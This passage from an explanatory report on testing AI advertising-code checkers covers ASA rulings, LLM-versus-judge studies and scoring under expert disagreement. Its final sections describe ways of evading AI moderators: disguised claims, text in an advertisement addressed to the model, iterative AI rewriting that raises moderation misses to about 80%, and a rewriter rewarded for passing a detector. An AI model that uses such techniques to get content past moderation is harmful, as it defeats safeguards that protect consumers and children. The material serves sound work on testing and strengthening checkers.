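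Nunes and colleagues call these results mixed, which seems fair. The results are evidence against simple memorization, because most of the models didn't reproduce the human pattern. But a model that understands a rule well shouldn't change its verdict because of an irrelevant sentence about seconds.

For someone choosing a checker, the differences between the models are more useful. These are the shares of cases in which two of the older models found a breach after the instruction to reflect:

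| Model | Only the wording broken (guide dog) | Only the purpose defeated (parrot) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 49% |

Claude 3 Opus treated nearly every guide dog as a breach of the rule and allowed about three-quarters of the parrots in. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rule much less literally. Both models are now old, but their difference shows that testing one model can't replace testing another.

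The last experiment tested five models released by early July 2026 that let users set how much the model reasons before answering. Three of them, including GPT-5.5, showed no detectable change between low, medium and high effort. Claude Sonnet 5 became less literal as effort increased, with the effect of breaking the wording falling from 79 percentage points at low effort to 76 at medium and 69 at high. GPT-OSS 120B also moved towards purpose at higher effort and found fewer breaches overall.

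A ten-point shift is large enough to matter, so a tester should use the same effort setting that the checker uses in practice. But more reasoning didn't necessarily mean more thought about purpose. Nunes and colleagues read a small sample of the models' written reasoning and found that most of it relied on the wording, even in cases where only the purpose was at stake.

### A car accident before GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

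Another set of experiments makes language models look far more rigid. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). A woman suffered severe injuries while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

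Klerman and Spamann varied three things:

- **The legal test.** Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the state in which the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived.
- **The location.** The accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. The Wyoming rule and the South Dakota standard therefore always pointed to different states.
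- **The people.** Details such as a job as a paramedic or a drug dealer made either the driver or the passenger more sympathetic. These details had no bearing on the legal answer.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each of the eight combinations. It reached the designated legal outcome in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree.

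| Legal test | Designated outcome | GPT-5 | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | Nebraska, full award | 50 of 50 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Wyoming's rule | Kansas, capped award | 50 of 50 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| South Dakota's standard | Nebraska, full award | 50 of 50 | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| South Dakota's standard | Kansas, capped award | 50 of 50 | 6 of 23 (26%) |

The judges reached the designated outcome in 77% of cases under the rule and 46% under the standard. Lawyers would expect a lower figure under the standard because standards leave more to judgement. But only 13 judges decided under the rule, and Klerman and Spamann say there is weak evidence at best that rules constrain judges more than standards do.

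The size of the award seems to have mattered too. Judges reached the designated outcome in 70% of cases when that outcome gave the passenger the full sum and in 32% when it triggered the cap. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's award by two-thirds. Both Wyoming judges who avoided the cap cited a public-policy exception.

This is one reason Posner and Saran doubt that every departure from the designated outcome was an error. Legal realists, who hold that judges respond to more than formal rules, argue that such departures can prevent injustice and help the law develop. The South Dakota standard also allows more than one answer. Judges must consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. According to an official comment, a shared home state is only "likely" to prevail,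 so a judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident may have been using the discretion the standard gives.

If that is right, only the Wyoming cases offer a clear comparison, and 10 correct decisions out of 13 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 92%. But many of the departures in South Dakota were plain mistakes. Of the 26 judges who departed from the designated outcome there, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states, even though the driver had moved after the accident and the standard depends on where people lived when it happened.

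Posner and Saran also tested seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, and GPT-4o reached 90%. GPT-4.1 was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule, so its overall score of 50% could be mistaken for guessing. It seems to have chosen the friends' home state whatever the law required. An average score could hide a similar fault in an advertising checker, so a tester should report the score for each condition.

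### The earlier war-crimes study

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used with 31 judges. The defendant, a military chief, had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some versions of the case included a precedent for upholding the conviction and others a precedent for reversing it. The defendant's conduct also varied: he had either expressed deep regret and joined a reconciliation commission or mocked the court and shown no remorse.

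When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did about 91% of law students but only about 40% of judges. Across the whole experiment, GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character, while the judges responded to the defendant's character and largely ignored the precedent. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) describes the judges' and students' results as "diametrically opposed".

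The comparison has some weaknesses. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so the judges were free to reject it. The trial judgment and precedents were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries of them.

Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. One of their explanations is that models learn law from published opinions and textbooks, which present judges as simply applying the law. Posner called this account the "official story" in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* A checker that learns from the ASA's rulings could have the same problem. If unstated considerations influence the Council, the checker won't learn them from the published reasons.

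### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Nunes and colleagues found that models give weight to a rule's purpose, while Posner and Saran found that the best models follow the law and ignore everything else. Both findings can be true because sympathy for a defendant isn't the purpose of a law. A restaurant manager could admit a guide dog because it doesn't disturb anyone, without considering whether its owner is likeable. Similarly, a judge who avoided the Kansas cap may have wanted a fair result for the passenger, but that isn't the purpose of a test for choosing between two states' laws. Of these experiments, only those by Nunes and colleagues tested a rule's wording against its purpose.

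The studies also compared the models with different groups of people. Nunes and colleagues used members of the public, and Posner and Saran used mainly federal judges. Since judges and law students reacted in opposite ways to the same war-crimes file, a finding that a model decides "like a human" means little unless we know which humans it was compared with.

None of these experiments tested advertising regulators. The ASA Council does not closely resemble either group. Most of its members come from outside advertising, but specialist staff advise them and the Code requires them to consider its spirit. Council members may well give purpose more weight than Nunes's participants did, but nobody has measured this.

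The instructions could also explain some of the difference. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide on the basis of justice disregarded the legal rules, while people balanced the two. Giving the models precedents or asking them for reasons had little effect, but they became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide. Asking for a prediction also suits an advertising checker better, since its job is to predict the Council's verdict.

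### One beer advertisement in four placements

To run the restaurant test on an advertising code, a tester needs a rule whose wording and purpose can lead to different rulings on the same advertisement. The ban on health claims for alcohol is a poor choice because the Code's definition covers claims that an advertisement only suggests or implies. It is therefore hard to write an advertisement that defeats the ban's purpose without breaking its wording.

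The 25% limit on under-18s in an audience, in rule 18.15, works better. Its evident purpose is to keep alcohol advertisements away from children. Online, an advertiser can choose which of a platform's users see an advertisement, so the platform's audience may look very different from the people the advertisement reaches. The tester can use the same picture of a beer can four times and change only the platform's audience and the chosen viewers:

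| Platform's users under 18 | Who sees the advertisement | Wording | Purpose | Likely expert verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Followers of school exam channels | Broken | Defeated | Breach |
| 30% | Only users who have proved they are over 25 | Broken | Respected | Probably acceptable, but open to dispute |
| 20% | Followers of school exam channels | Respected | Defeated | Breach |
| 20% | Only users who have proved they are over 25 | Respected | Respected | Acceptable |

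The model's instructions should define "audience" as everyone who uses the platform. Otherwise, a model could approve the advertisement shown to over-25s on the 30% platform by taking "audience" to mean the people who saw it. The tester couldn't then tell whether the model had considered the rule's purpose or only read the word differently.

The expert verdicts in the table are predictions. Specialists would probably find the advertisement aimed at exam channels on the 20% platform in breach, because rule 1.2 requires advertisers to respect the Code's spirit. Another part of rule 18.15 also forbids directing alcohol advertising at under-18s through the choice of medium or context. The tester should leave that part out at first, because it states the rule's purpose and a model that reads rules literally could pass the test by applying it. Restoring it in a second run would show how much the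 fuller text helps.

The advertisement shown to over-25s on the 30% platform is harder to label. Under Rule 1.2, advertisers are expected to follow the code's wording as well as its purpose, so a strict specialist could find a breach. But the ASA asked Au Vodka what it had done to keep children from seeing its posts, which suggests that reliable age checks would count in an advertiser's favour.

The specialists should judge whether the advertisement breaks the rule's wording, whether it defeats the rule's purpose, and whether the ASA would uphold a complaint. Different people should answer the last question, because having just called an advertisement a breach of the wording could influence someone's answer. If the specialists can't agree on the first two answers, the tester should rewrite the item.

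One group of four advertisements isn't enough, because the result may reflect something peculiar to beer or exam channels. Running the model more often on the same four reduces only the randomness in its answers, so a tester needs perhaps 20 such groups, covering several rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people break rules, lists reasons a person may break the letter of a rule but not its spirit, which are useful for writing the guide-dog cases. The rule-makers may never have considered the situation, they may not have known something the person knows, or they may have phrased the rule badly.

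The tester should show the model each advertisement in a separate conversation, so that it can't compare the four versions and guess what the test is about. Two more variations are worth adding:

- **State the purpose in half the runs.** If the purpose affects verdicts only when the instructions explain it, the model can use a purpose but isn't inferring one from the rule.
- **Change the advertiser.** A struggling family brewery and a multinational should get the same verdict for the same placement. This borrows the sympathy test from the experiments with judges.

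### Calculating the two weights

Suppose the tester runs a model 50 times on each placement and asks a group of specialists for their verdicts. The figures below are invented.

| Placement | Model's runs that find a breach | Specialists who find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 30% under 18, exam channels | 100% | 100% |
| 30% under 18, over-25s only | 80% | 20% |
| 20% under 18, exam channels | 30% | 90% |
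| 20% under 18, over-25s only | 0% | 0% |

The weight of the wording is the average rise in breach verdicts when the platform changes from 20% to 30% under-18s and the viewers stay the same. For the model, the rise is from 30% to 100% with exam channels and from 0% to 80% with over-25s:

wording weight = [(100 − 30) + (80 − 0)] ÷ 2 = 75 points

The weight of the purpose is the average rise when the viewers change from over-25s to followers of exam channels and the platform stays the same:

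purpose weight = [(100 − 80) + (30 − 0)] ÷ 2 = 25 points

The same calculation gives the specialists a wording weight of 15 and a purpose weight of 85. The model's answers match the specialists' exactly on the two easy placements, but the weights on wording and purpose are very different.

Easy cases can't show how the model divides weight between wording and purpose, because they determine only the sum of the two weights. That sum always equals the difference between the easy placements, here 100 − 0 = 100. The gap between the weights always equals the difference between the two placements in which wording and purpose conflict, here 80 − 30 = 50, so finding the division requires conflicting cases.

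The aim is to match the specialists' weights, so a higher purpose weight isn't always better. A checker that ignored the wording altogether would have a purpose weight of 100, and it would always clear the placement that 20% of the specialists condemned.

Two checkers that give wording and purpose equal weight can also behave in opposite ways when the two conflict. Suppose one checker finds a breach only when an advertisement both breaks the wording and defeats the purpose, while another finds a breach when it does either. Both have weights of 50 and 50, but the first flags neither of the conflicting placements and the second flags both. A tester should therefore publish the four percentages along with the weights. With 20 groups of advertisements, the tester can calculate the weights for each group, average them, and use the variation between groups to estimate the averages' uncertainty.

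If the wording weight is too high, the tester can add rule 1.2 to the instructions and run the test again. The tester should then check both conflicting placements, because Katz and Zamir's models tended to swing from one extreme to the other when their instructions changed. A checker told to enforce the Code's spirit might start catching advertisements aimed at exam channels but also stop applying the 25% limit whenever an advertiser promised to show its advertisements only to adults.

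## Cases on which human experts disagree

In the invented beer example, a fifth of the specialists ruled against one placement and the rest cleared it. A checker that gives a single verdict can't match both groups. Real advertisements also divide people, for several reasons.

The wording may support more than one reading. Mason describes a poster for Fireball, an alcoholic drink, that had the words "go for the double!" beside a dartboard and two shot glasses. The advertiser said this was a common darts expression. The ASA thought the glasses, which seemed to be overflowing, suggested excess, and ruled that the poster encouraged people to drink multiple measures. Two careful readers could disagree about this poster, and more information wouldn't settle it.

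Other disagreements come from missing facts. Whether a retired footballer appeals strongly to teenagers depends partly on how many of them follow him on social media, which his picture doesn't show. People who disagree about him may agree once they see the figures.

Experts may also have different versions of a rule in mind. In October 2022, CAP changed its test for whether gambling advertisements appeal to under-18s, so someone who learned the old test could approve an advertisement that a colleague using the new one would reject. The tester can prevent this by giving both experts the same version of the Code.

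### From "particular" to "strong" appeal

The old test was whether an advertisement had "particular appeal" to under-18s, meaning that it appealed to them more than to adults. The new test is whether it has "strong appeal" to under-18s, however much adults like it. In *Responding to the findings of the GambleAware Final Synthesis Report* (2022), CAP and BCAP (which writes the broadcast code) give the example of a famous footballer, whose use in an advertisement would seldom have failed the old test because he appeals to all ages. The Betting and Gaming Council, a trade body, objected that the new test would still be quite subjective. The committees responded with detailed guidance but acknowledged that it could not cover every eventuality.

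The ASA's ruling on an older television advertisement for Foxy Bingo shows what changed. In the advertisement, an actor dressed as a fox in a suit sang and danced on Brighton Pier and rode a rollercoaster. The ASA accepted that the fox, music and funfair were likely to appeal to a wide age range, including children, but cleared the advertisement because they were unlikely to appeal to children *more* than to adults, and because the broadcaster had to keep it away from children's programmes.

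Under the new test, the fox's appeal to adults would be no defence. The advertisement would probably fail, but the ASA did not establish how strongly the fox appealed to children, and an actor in a costume is less childlike than a cartoon. The cartoon casino mascot from the GUARDEN example is a clearer case. Suppose children and adults both rate its appeal 8 out of 10, and anything above 6 counts as strong. The mascot passes the old test because it appeals no more to children than to adults, but it fails the new one because its appeal to children is strong.

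The new test still leaves plenty to judgement. In a 2026 ruling on the online casino Mr Vegas, the ASA considered four pictures from a single Facebook advertisement:

| Picture | Advertiser's argument | ASA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Pink cartoon elephant | Surreal, with intimidating eyes | Strong appeal: "cute" and reminiscent of children's cartoons |
| Robot shark | An aggressive predator, not a child-friendly character | Strong appeal: not cute, but exaggerated and brightly coloured |
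| Fisherman with a large fish | A bearded adult enjoying a pastime for adults | Acceptable: muted clothes and a fairly lifelike fish |
| "Sweet Bonanza" in bubbly lettering | A logo with no character | Acceptable: nothing specific that would appeal strongly |

The advertisement broke the rule because of the elephant and the shark. A reasonable specialist might have accepted the shark or objected to the candy-coloured lettering, so a tester should collect judgments on each element as well as on the whole advertisement.

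### Which footballers have strong appeal?

On 27 May 2026, the ASA published two rulings on footballers in gambling advertisements. It cleared a Betway post featuring Thierry Henry and ruled against Oddschecker, a site that compares bookmakers' odds, for posts featuring Harry Kane and Erling Haaland.

The ASA decided the Oddschecker case without any follower counts. Kane captained England and Haaland held the record for most goals in a Premier League season, and CAP's guidance treats such players as high risk. Oddschecker had restricted its account to adults, but the ASA cited research estimating that 20% of 8- to 17-year-olds with their own online profile were registered as 18 or older. Oddschecker doesn't take bets itself, so the ASA used the gambling rules as a guide and found a breach of rule 1.3, the general rule on social responsibility.

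Henry's case depended much more on data. He had left the Premier League in 2007, returned only for a short loan in 2012, and worked mainly as a pundit for an American network. Under CAP's guidance, 100,000 follower accounts registered to under-18s indicate strong appeal, but an advertisement can still be unacceptable with fewer. Henry had 177,120 under-18 followers on Instagram worldwide. Betway assumed that 11% of them were in the UK, the same share as among his followers of all ages, and arrived at 19,483. The ASA accepted this as a reasonable estimate. The true figure would have to be about five times the estimate to reach 100,000.

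In October 2025, the ASA had reissued a ruling against Sky Bet over another retired player turned pundit, Gary Neville. His punditry alone would have made him a "moderate risk", but the ASA counted about 135,000 under-18 accounts following him on Instagram and X and found that he appealed strongly to under-18s. Lewis Silkin's *What's Gary Neville got that Thierry Henry hasn't?* (2026) objects that some teenagers probably followed him on both platforms. The ASA acknowledged this but said that advertisers without data on duplication should assume each account belongs to a different person.

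Removing double counting would bring the total below 100,000 only if nearly two-thirds of Neville's under-18 followers on X also followed him on Instagram. The total also left out TikTok, where he had 963,400 followers of unknown age. A bigger difference between the cases is that the ASA used a UK estimate for Henry but didn't exclude Neville's followers abroad. Worldwide, Henry had more under-18 followers than the 135,000 found for Neville. Neville's audience is probably much more British, so both verdicts may be right, but the Neville ruling doesn't include the UK figure needed to compare them.

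CAP's *Enforcement Notice Gambling ads with strong appeal to under 18s* lists two similar decisions about other sports. The ASA ruled against the use of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton but cleared the use of the former cricketer Stuart Broad, who had few under-18 followers. A model that sees only the pictures would have to guess at follower numbers.

### The same advertisements, upheld and then cleared

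The ASA has also disagreed with itself, reversing one of its rulings on appeal. In December 2024, the bookmaker Ladbrokes advertised reward tokens called "Ladbucks" on television and a streaming service. In June 2025, the ASA upheld two complaints about the advertisements. According to MediaWrites' *ASA reverses Ladbrokes Ladbucks ruling on appeal*, the ASA thought that the name, the coins and the references to a store and an arcade would remind under-18s of V-Bucks and Robux, the currencies in the video games Fortnite and Roblox.

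Ladbrokes asked for an independent review, and in April 2026 the ASA reversed its decision. The ASA still found the Ladbuck and the V-Buck similar because both were round, with shiny borders and initials in the middle. But it now attributed the poker-chip design to adult gambling, and noted that the Ladbuck was dark red and the V-Buck bright blue. It concluded that the similarities were "not obvious enough" to give the advertisements strong appeal. Wiggin's *Ladbucks ads cleared on appeal* suggests that Ladbrokes' detailed evidence, including comparisons of token designs, was decisive.

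A test set built in 2025 would have labelled these advertisements as breaches and marked a checker wrong for giving what is now the official answer. Replacing the label would correct the scoring, but the tester should also record that the case was close.

### When is a "less healthy" food identifiable?

The food rules that began in January 2026 look more precise. They ban paid online advertisements for identifiable "less healthy" products, and a nutrient score and a list of legal categories determine which products are less healthy. It is harder to decide whether people could reasonably be expected to identify an advertisement as being for a particular less healthy product. Advertisements that promote a brand are exempt unless they depict a specific less healthy product.

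One of the first rulings concerned a television advertisement for the travel company On the Beach, in which a boy briefly took a chocolate doughnut from an airport lounge buffet. Lewis Silkin reports that the ASA cleared it because the doughnut was incidental to an advertisement for holidays and free lounge access. Lewis Silkin's commentator wondered what the point of the rules was if they allowed this. By contrast, The Grocer reports that the ASA decided an advertisement for the grocery service Amazon Fresh was also "for" the three products it showed, including a Creme Egg Easter egg.

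The ASA upheld a complaint about an Instagram advertisement for M&M's because of the shape and colour of a cartoon character. The advertisement showed two M&M's characters, one round and green, the other oval and yellow, but no packaging or real sweets. The ASA thought people would identify it as an advertisement for M&M's, all of which were less healthy, so the remaining question was whether the brand exemption applied. Several varieties of M&M's are round, so the green character didn't depict a specific product. Only Peanut M&M's are oval, and their packets are the same yellow as the other character, so the ASA found that the yellow character did depict a specific product, Peanut M&M's.

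Mars, the manufacturer, had pointed out that the yellow character also appeared on packets of other varieties. *M&Ms must adapt brand assets after odd LHF mascot ban*, from the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre, describes the subject as a grey area. On the ASA's reasoning, an advertisement with only the green character would probably have been acceptable, so the two almost identical advertisements would make a useful test pair.

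In a case about Cadbury and the convenience store chain Costcutter, an Instagram video was lawful even though what it advertised was identifiable. The video showed a cartoon rabbit and coloured eggs marked "Cadbury treats", and linked to a page with photographs of Creme Eggs and other products. The ASA said the linked page could help people identify what the video was for, but the regulations allowed it to consider only the video itself when deciding whether the brand exemption applied. The cartoon eggs didn't match the speckled colours of Mini Eggs or the foil designs of Cadbury's Easter eggs, so the video was exempt. The linked page, which showed specific products, broke the rule.

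A checker that stopped after the "identifiable" step would get the Cadbury video wrong. The case is difficult, but specialists who followed the steps might well agree on it, so testers shouldn't assume that every complicated case is contested. Other food cases can be settled by supplying a missing fact. Lewis Silkin reports that the ASA cleared a Papa John's advertisement because the pizza shown didn't count as "less healthy", and the only version that did had a different number of slices.

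### Do models hide the disagreement?

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that it is harmful for a language model to settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people normally work out and contest meanings. They call this "ambiguity collapse", and they use "ambiguity" to cover both words with distinct meanings, such as "double" on the Fireball poster, and words with no clear boundary, such as "strong". One harm they describe is that a model forces borderline cases into a definite category. A model might condemn the robot shark as confidently as it condemned Harry Kane, and its users wouldn't learn that the shark was a much closer call.

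Regulators also settle on one interpretation. The ASA Council has to decide whether an advertisement broke the Code, and its rulings on Henry, Neville and the shark mention no votes or dissents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that institutions constantly settle ambiguous terms and that models often have to choose a meaning to be useful. They see three differences between models and institutions. People consult models on a huge scale, so any tendency spreads widely. Users often treat a model's answer as final. Institutional decisions usually have identifiable authors, traceable reasoning and ways to challenge them. Ladbrokes, for example, successfully challenged the first ruling in the Ladbucks case.

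The reply justifies the Council in giving a single verdict, but not a checker in withholding its uncertainty. When a specialist reviews each flag, the checker can report a 60% chance of a breach and explain the competing readings. It shouldn't explain every advertisement at length, because its main use is to sort thousands of them quickly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often models settle on one reading of an ambiguous advertising case, so this still needs to be tested.

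### Split labels, abstention and referral

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to ask, say, ten specialists for independent verdicts and record "6 of 10 see a breach" instead of "breach". They should all have the same facts and the same version of the Code, so that the split reflects differences in judgement.

The tester can then ask the checker for a probability and compare it with the verdict of a randomly chosen expert, counting a breach as 1 and no breach as 0. If *p* is the checker's probability and *s* is the share of experts who see a breach, the average squared error is:

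average squared error = (p − s)² + s(1 − s)

When 6 of 10 experts see a breach, a checker that is certain of a breach scores 0.40, and one that answers 60% scores 0.24, the best possible result. That 0.24 is s(1 − s), where s is the share of experts who see a breach. It comes from the experts' disagreement, and no checker can reduce it. Anything above it is the checker's own error, which the tester should report separately. Small differences in this error mean little, because with only ten experts, a 6-to-4 split is compatible with a true share of about 31% to 83% among all such experts.

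A tester can also let the checker abstain, but must penalize abstentions or the checker could avoid every difficult case. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong verdict, the checker should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 30%. It should therefore abstain on the advertisement that splits experts 6 to 4, because even the better verdict disagrees with 40% of them.

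Accuracy on the answered cases can be misleading. Imagine two checkers that each see 100 advertisements:

| | Answered | Correct | Accuracy when answering | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious checker | 50 | 48 | 96% | 2 + (50 × 0.3) = 17 |
| Bolder checker | 90 | 81 | 90% | 9 + (10 × 0.3) = 12 |

The cautious checker is more accurate on the cases it answers, but the bolder one is more useful at this price. The tester should always report the share of cases answered alongside accuracy.

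With referral, a person decides the cases on which the checker abstains. The tester should score the final decisions of the checker and the person together, and count the person's time. The right referral depends on why the case is difficult. For Henry, someone should ask the advertiser for follower data. For the robot shark, several specialists should vote, since asking one would add only one more opinion. Confusion between "particular" and "strong" appeal needs no referral if the checker has the correct version of the Code.

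### The highest score a checker can get

If 6 of 10 experts see a breach in an advertisement, a checker can match a randomly chosen expert at most 60% of the time, by answering "breach". The highest possible agreement rate for any advertisement is the share of experts who gave the more common verdict, and the highest possible rate for a test set is the average of those shares across its advertisements.

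The table shows this calculation for five invented advertisements. The last column shows how often two different experts, chosen at random from the ten, would agree.

| Experts who see a breach | Best single verdict | Ceiling for the checker | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Breach | 100% | 100% |
| 9 of 10 | Breach | 90% | 80% |
| 6 of 10 | Breach | 60% | 47% |
| 5 of 10 | Either | 50% | 44% |
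| 1 of 10 | No breach | 90% | 80% |
| **Average** | | **78%** | **70%** |

A checker that scored 74% on this set would be only four points below the best possible score. The last column also shows why a checker can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without having better judgement, since it only has to give the majority's answer each time.

The 78% ceiling applies when the tester compares the checker with individual experts. Each case has one official Council verdict, so a checker could in principle match every ruling, but in practice inconsistency in the Council's rulings limits how many it can match. The Ladbucks reversal shows that this limit exists, but one case isn't enough to estimate it.

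### How dropping contested cases inflates the score

Removing the advertisements on which experts disagree, on the grounds that they have no clear right answer, can raise a checker's score without any change to the checker. For example, dropping the 6-to-4 and 5-to-5 cases from the table would raise the score of a checker that always sided with the majority from 78% to 93%.

The effect is easier to miss when breaches are rare. In the ASA's alcohol trial, the regulator first estimated that there were about as many borderline advertisements as likely breaches. Suppose a sample of 1,000 advertisements contains 20 clear breaches, 20 borderline cases that specialists would want to see, and 960 acceptable advertisements. A checker flags 18 of the clear breaches, 8 of the borderline cases and 39 of the acceptable advertisements.

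| | All 1,000 | Borderline cases removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 26 of 40 (65%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Precision | 26 of 65 (40%) | 18 of 57 (32%) |
| Raw agreement | 94.7% | 95.8% |

Removing 2% of the advertisements raises recall by 25 percentage points but barely changes raw agreement. Precision falls because eight useful flags are no longer counted. A vendor who quoted only the 90% recall would imply that the checker misses a tenth of the problems, when it misses a third.

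It is better to keep the contested cases and report their scores separately, as the Dutch influencer study did with its ambiguous posts. Testers should use the experts' votes to decide which cases are contested before running the model. Otherwise, they can too easily excuse the model's mistakes as cases with no right answer.

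## Advertisements written to pass the checker

The advertisers in the rulings discussed so far wrote mainly for consumers. An advertiser who knows that a model will screen an advertisement can also write for the model, looking for a version that passes but still breaks the code. A checker's score on old rulings doesn't show how well it would detect this kind of adversarial drafting.

Some advertisements disguise a forbidden claim, for example with slang, an altered spelling or a picture, so the checker has to work out what the advertisement is claiming. Others comply with a rule's wording but defeat its purpose, like the beer advertisement shown to followers of exam channels on a platform with few under-18s. To catch these, the checker has to understand what the rule is for. An advertisement may also contain text addressed to the model, which the checker should treat as part of the advertisement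 and never as an instruction.

UK law bans advertising prescription-only medicines, including weight-loss injections, to the public. The ASA's *Protecting people from harmful ads for weight-loss medicines* reports that about 900 advertisements, from 38 of the 44 advertisers the ASA monitored, probably broke the rules. Many named a medicine such as Wegovy or showed a branded injection pen, but others used terms such as "jab" or "GLP1".

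One company traded as SkinnyJab. The ASA considered that consumers would take "skinny jab" to mean an injected weight-loss treatment, and a checker has to interpret the term the same way. Pharmacy Business reports that 56% of people use terms based on appearance, such as "skinny" or "slimming" jabs.

Another case depended less on vocabulary. Gordons LLP's *ASA ruling on weight-loss and wellness provider* (2026) describes three Black Friday emails from Voy. One showed a Wegovy pen, which is easy to detect. Another offered "Up to £70 OFF weight-loss plans". Even a checker that interprets each word of that offer correctly must still determine whether a discount on a plan advertises the medicine that comes with it. The ASA ruled against Voy. Chemist and Druggist's *'Crystal clear': ASA bans 'indirect' weight loss jab advertising* reports that nine rulings in July 2025 had already made clear that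 the ban covers indirect advertising.

These companies may simply have been using their customers' language. Their advertisements would still be hard for a checker in the same ways as deliberately evasive ones.

### Disguised claims in Chinese online shops

*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published at the SIGIR conference in 2026) tested models on disguised claims from Chinese e-commerce sites. Its test set contains 2,833 texts and 13,961 images across six product groups: body shaping, height growth, weight loss, men's health, women's health and health supplements. The researchers worked with advertising experts to draw up rules for each group from Chinese advertising law.

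The researchers gave 26 models the rules for a product group and asked which categories of violation, if any, each text or image fell under. Three experts independently did the same task. An exact match required the right set of categories, while a partial match required at least one correct category.

| | Best model, exact match | Experts, exact match | Best model, partial match | Experts, partial match |
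|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 31.6% (GPT-4.1) | 57.0% | 54.6% (DeepSeek-R1) | 69.3% |
| Images | 27.0% (GPT-4o) | 51.4% | 58.8% (Claude 3.7) | 69.2% |

The experts did much better than the models, but the task was hard for them too. Their chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.69 on texts and 0.75 on images. The scores also don't show how many disguised breaches the models cleared, which is what a regulator would most want to know. Because "no violation" was one of the categories, a wrong answer could be a miss, a false alarm or the wrong kind of breach.

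The researchers chose the items in a way that lowered the models' scores. They started with 25,380 texts and 48,000 images, took a varied sample, and dropped every item on which all their screening models agreed. This removed the easy cases, so the models would probably do better on evasive advertisements in general. But this step would also have removed any advertisement that fooled every model in the same way.

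The labelling may have helped the models slightly, because labels that agreed with them got less scrutiny. An expert's first label stood if it matched the predictions of three leading models. If it didn't, the experts labelled the item again, and five of them voted if there was still a mismatch.

The models struggled partly because the categories overlapped, with many products advertised for both health and weight loss. In a second test, Xu and colleagues merged the overlapping categories and gave the models the rules for all six product groups at once. GPT-4.1's exact score on texts rose from 31.6% to 53.8%, while its partial score rose only from 52.7% to 59.2%. So the model had often confused similar rules, which matters less to a regulator than missing a breach. The 53.8% isn't comparable with the experts' 57.0%, because the experts worked with the original categories.

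Xu and colleagues also sorted 100 of GPT-4o's errors by cause. Although the test was built around disguise, the model had more trouble applying the rules than reading the advertisements. In 79 of the errors, it had found the offending detail but failed to connect it to a rule (46) or misunderstood the rule (33). Another 20 came from overlooked, missing or distorted information, and one from an invented detail. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, 64 errors involved the rules and 35 involved the information in the advertisement.

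### Newer models and repeated rewriting

All the models tested in EVADE-Bench are now old, and its advertisements don't change in response to a model's verdict. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used 5,002 Chinese texts that had escaped online platforms' moderation until users reported them. The texts included gambling promotions, spam, abuse and posts steering customers away from the platform.

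Seven leading models missed an average of 38.4% of the original texts. After another AI system repeatedly rewrote the texts, the models missed an average of 80.3%, counting only rewrites in which an automatic judge still recognised the harmful meaning.

The original texts had already got past a moderation system, so these models probably miss ordinary violations less than 38.4% of the time. The rise of 42 percentage points is more informative, although it depends on the rewriter. The success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro was 73% with the main rewriting model and 40% with another. A tester who uses a weak rewriter could wrongly conclude that a checker is robust.

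People then reviewed 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and judged that 81.3% still conveyed the original harm. The models were right to pass the rest, which no longer conveyed it. The automatic judge matched the human verdicts only 60.7% of the time, less often than if it had labelled every rewrite harmful. Jian and colleagues conclude that the automatic score can't replace human judgment.

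### A system that rewrites advertisements until they comply

Rewriting can also help advertisers who want to follow the rules. *R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Chinese internet company Tencent for video advertisements that a platform has rejected. The system extracts the speech and on-screen text, rewrites the offending sentences, and inserts the new words into the video in a copy of the speaker's voice.

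The researchers trained the rewriting model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and receives a numerical reward for each. In the final stage, a rewrite earned 5 points for passing the platform's own violation detector. It could earn at most 1 more point in total for using the right format, making few edits, and producing fluent text that kept the advertiser's meaning. The points for edits and meaning counted only if the rewrite passed the detector.

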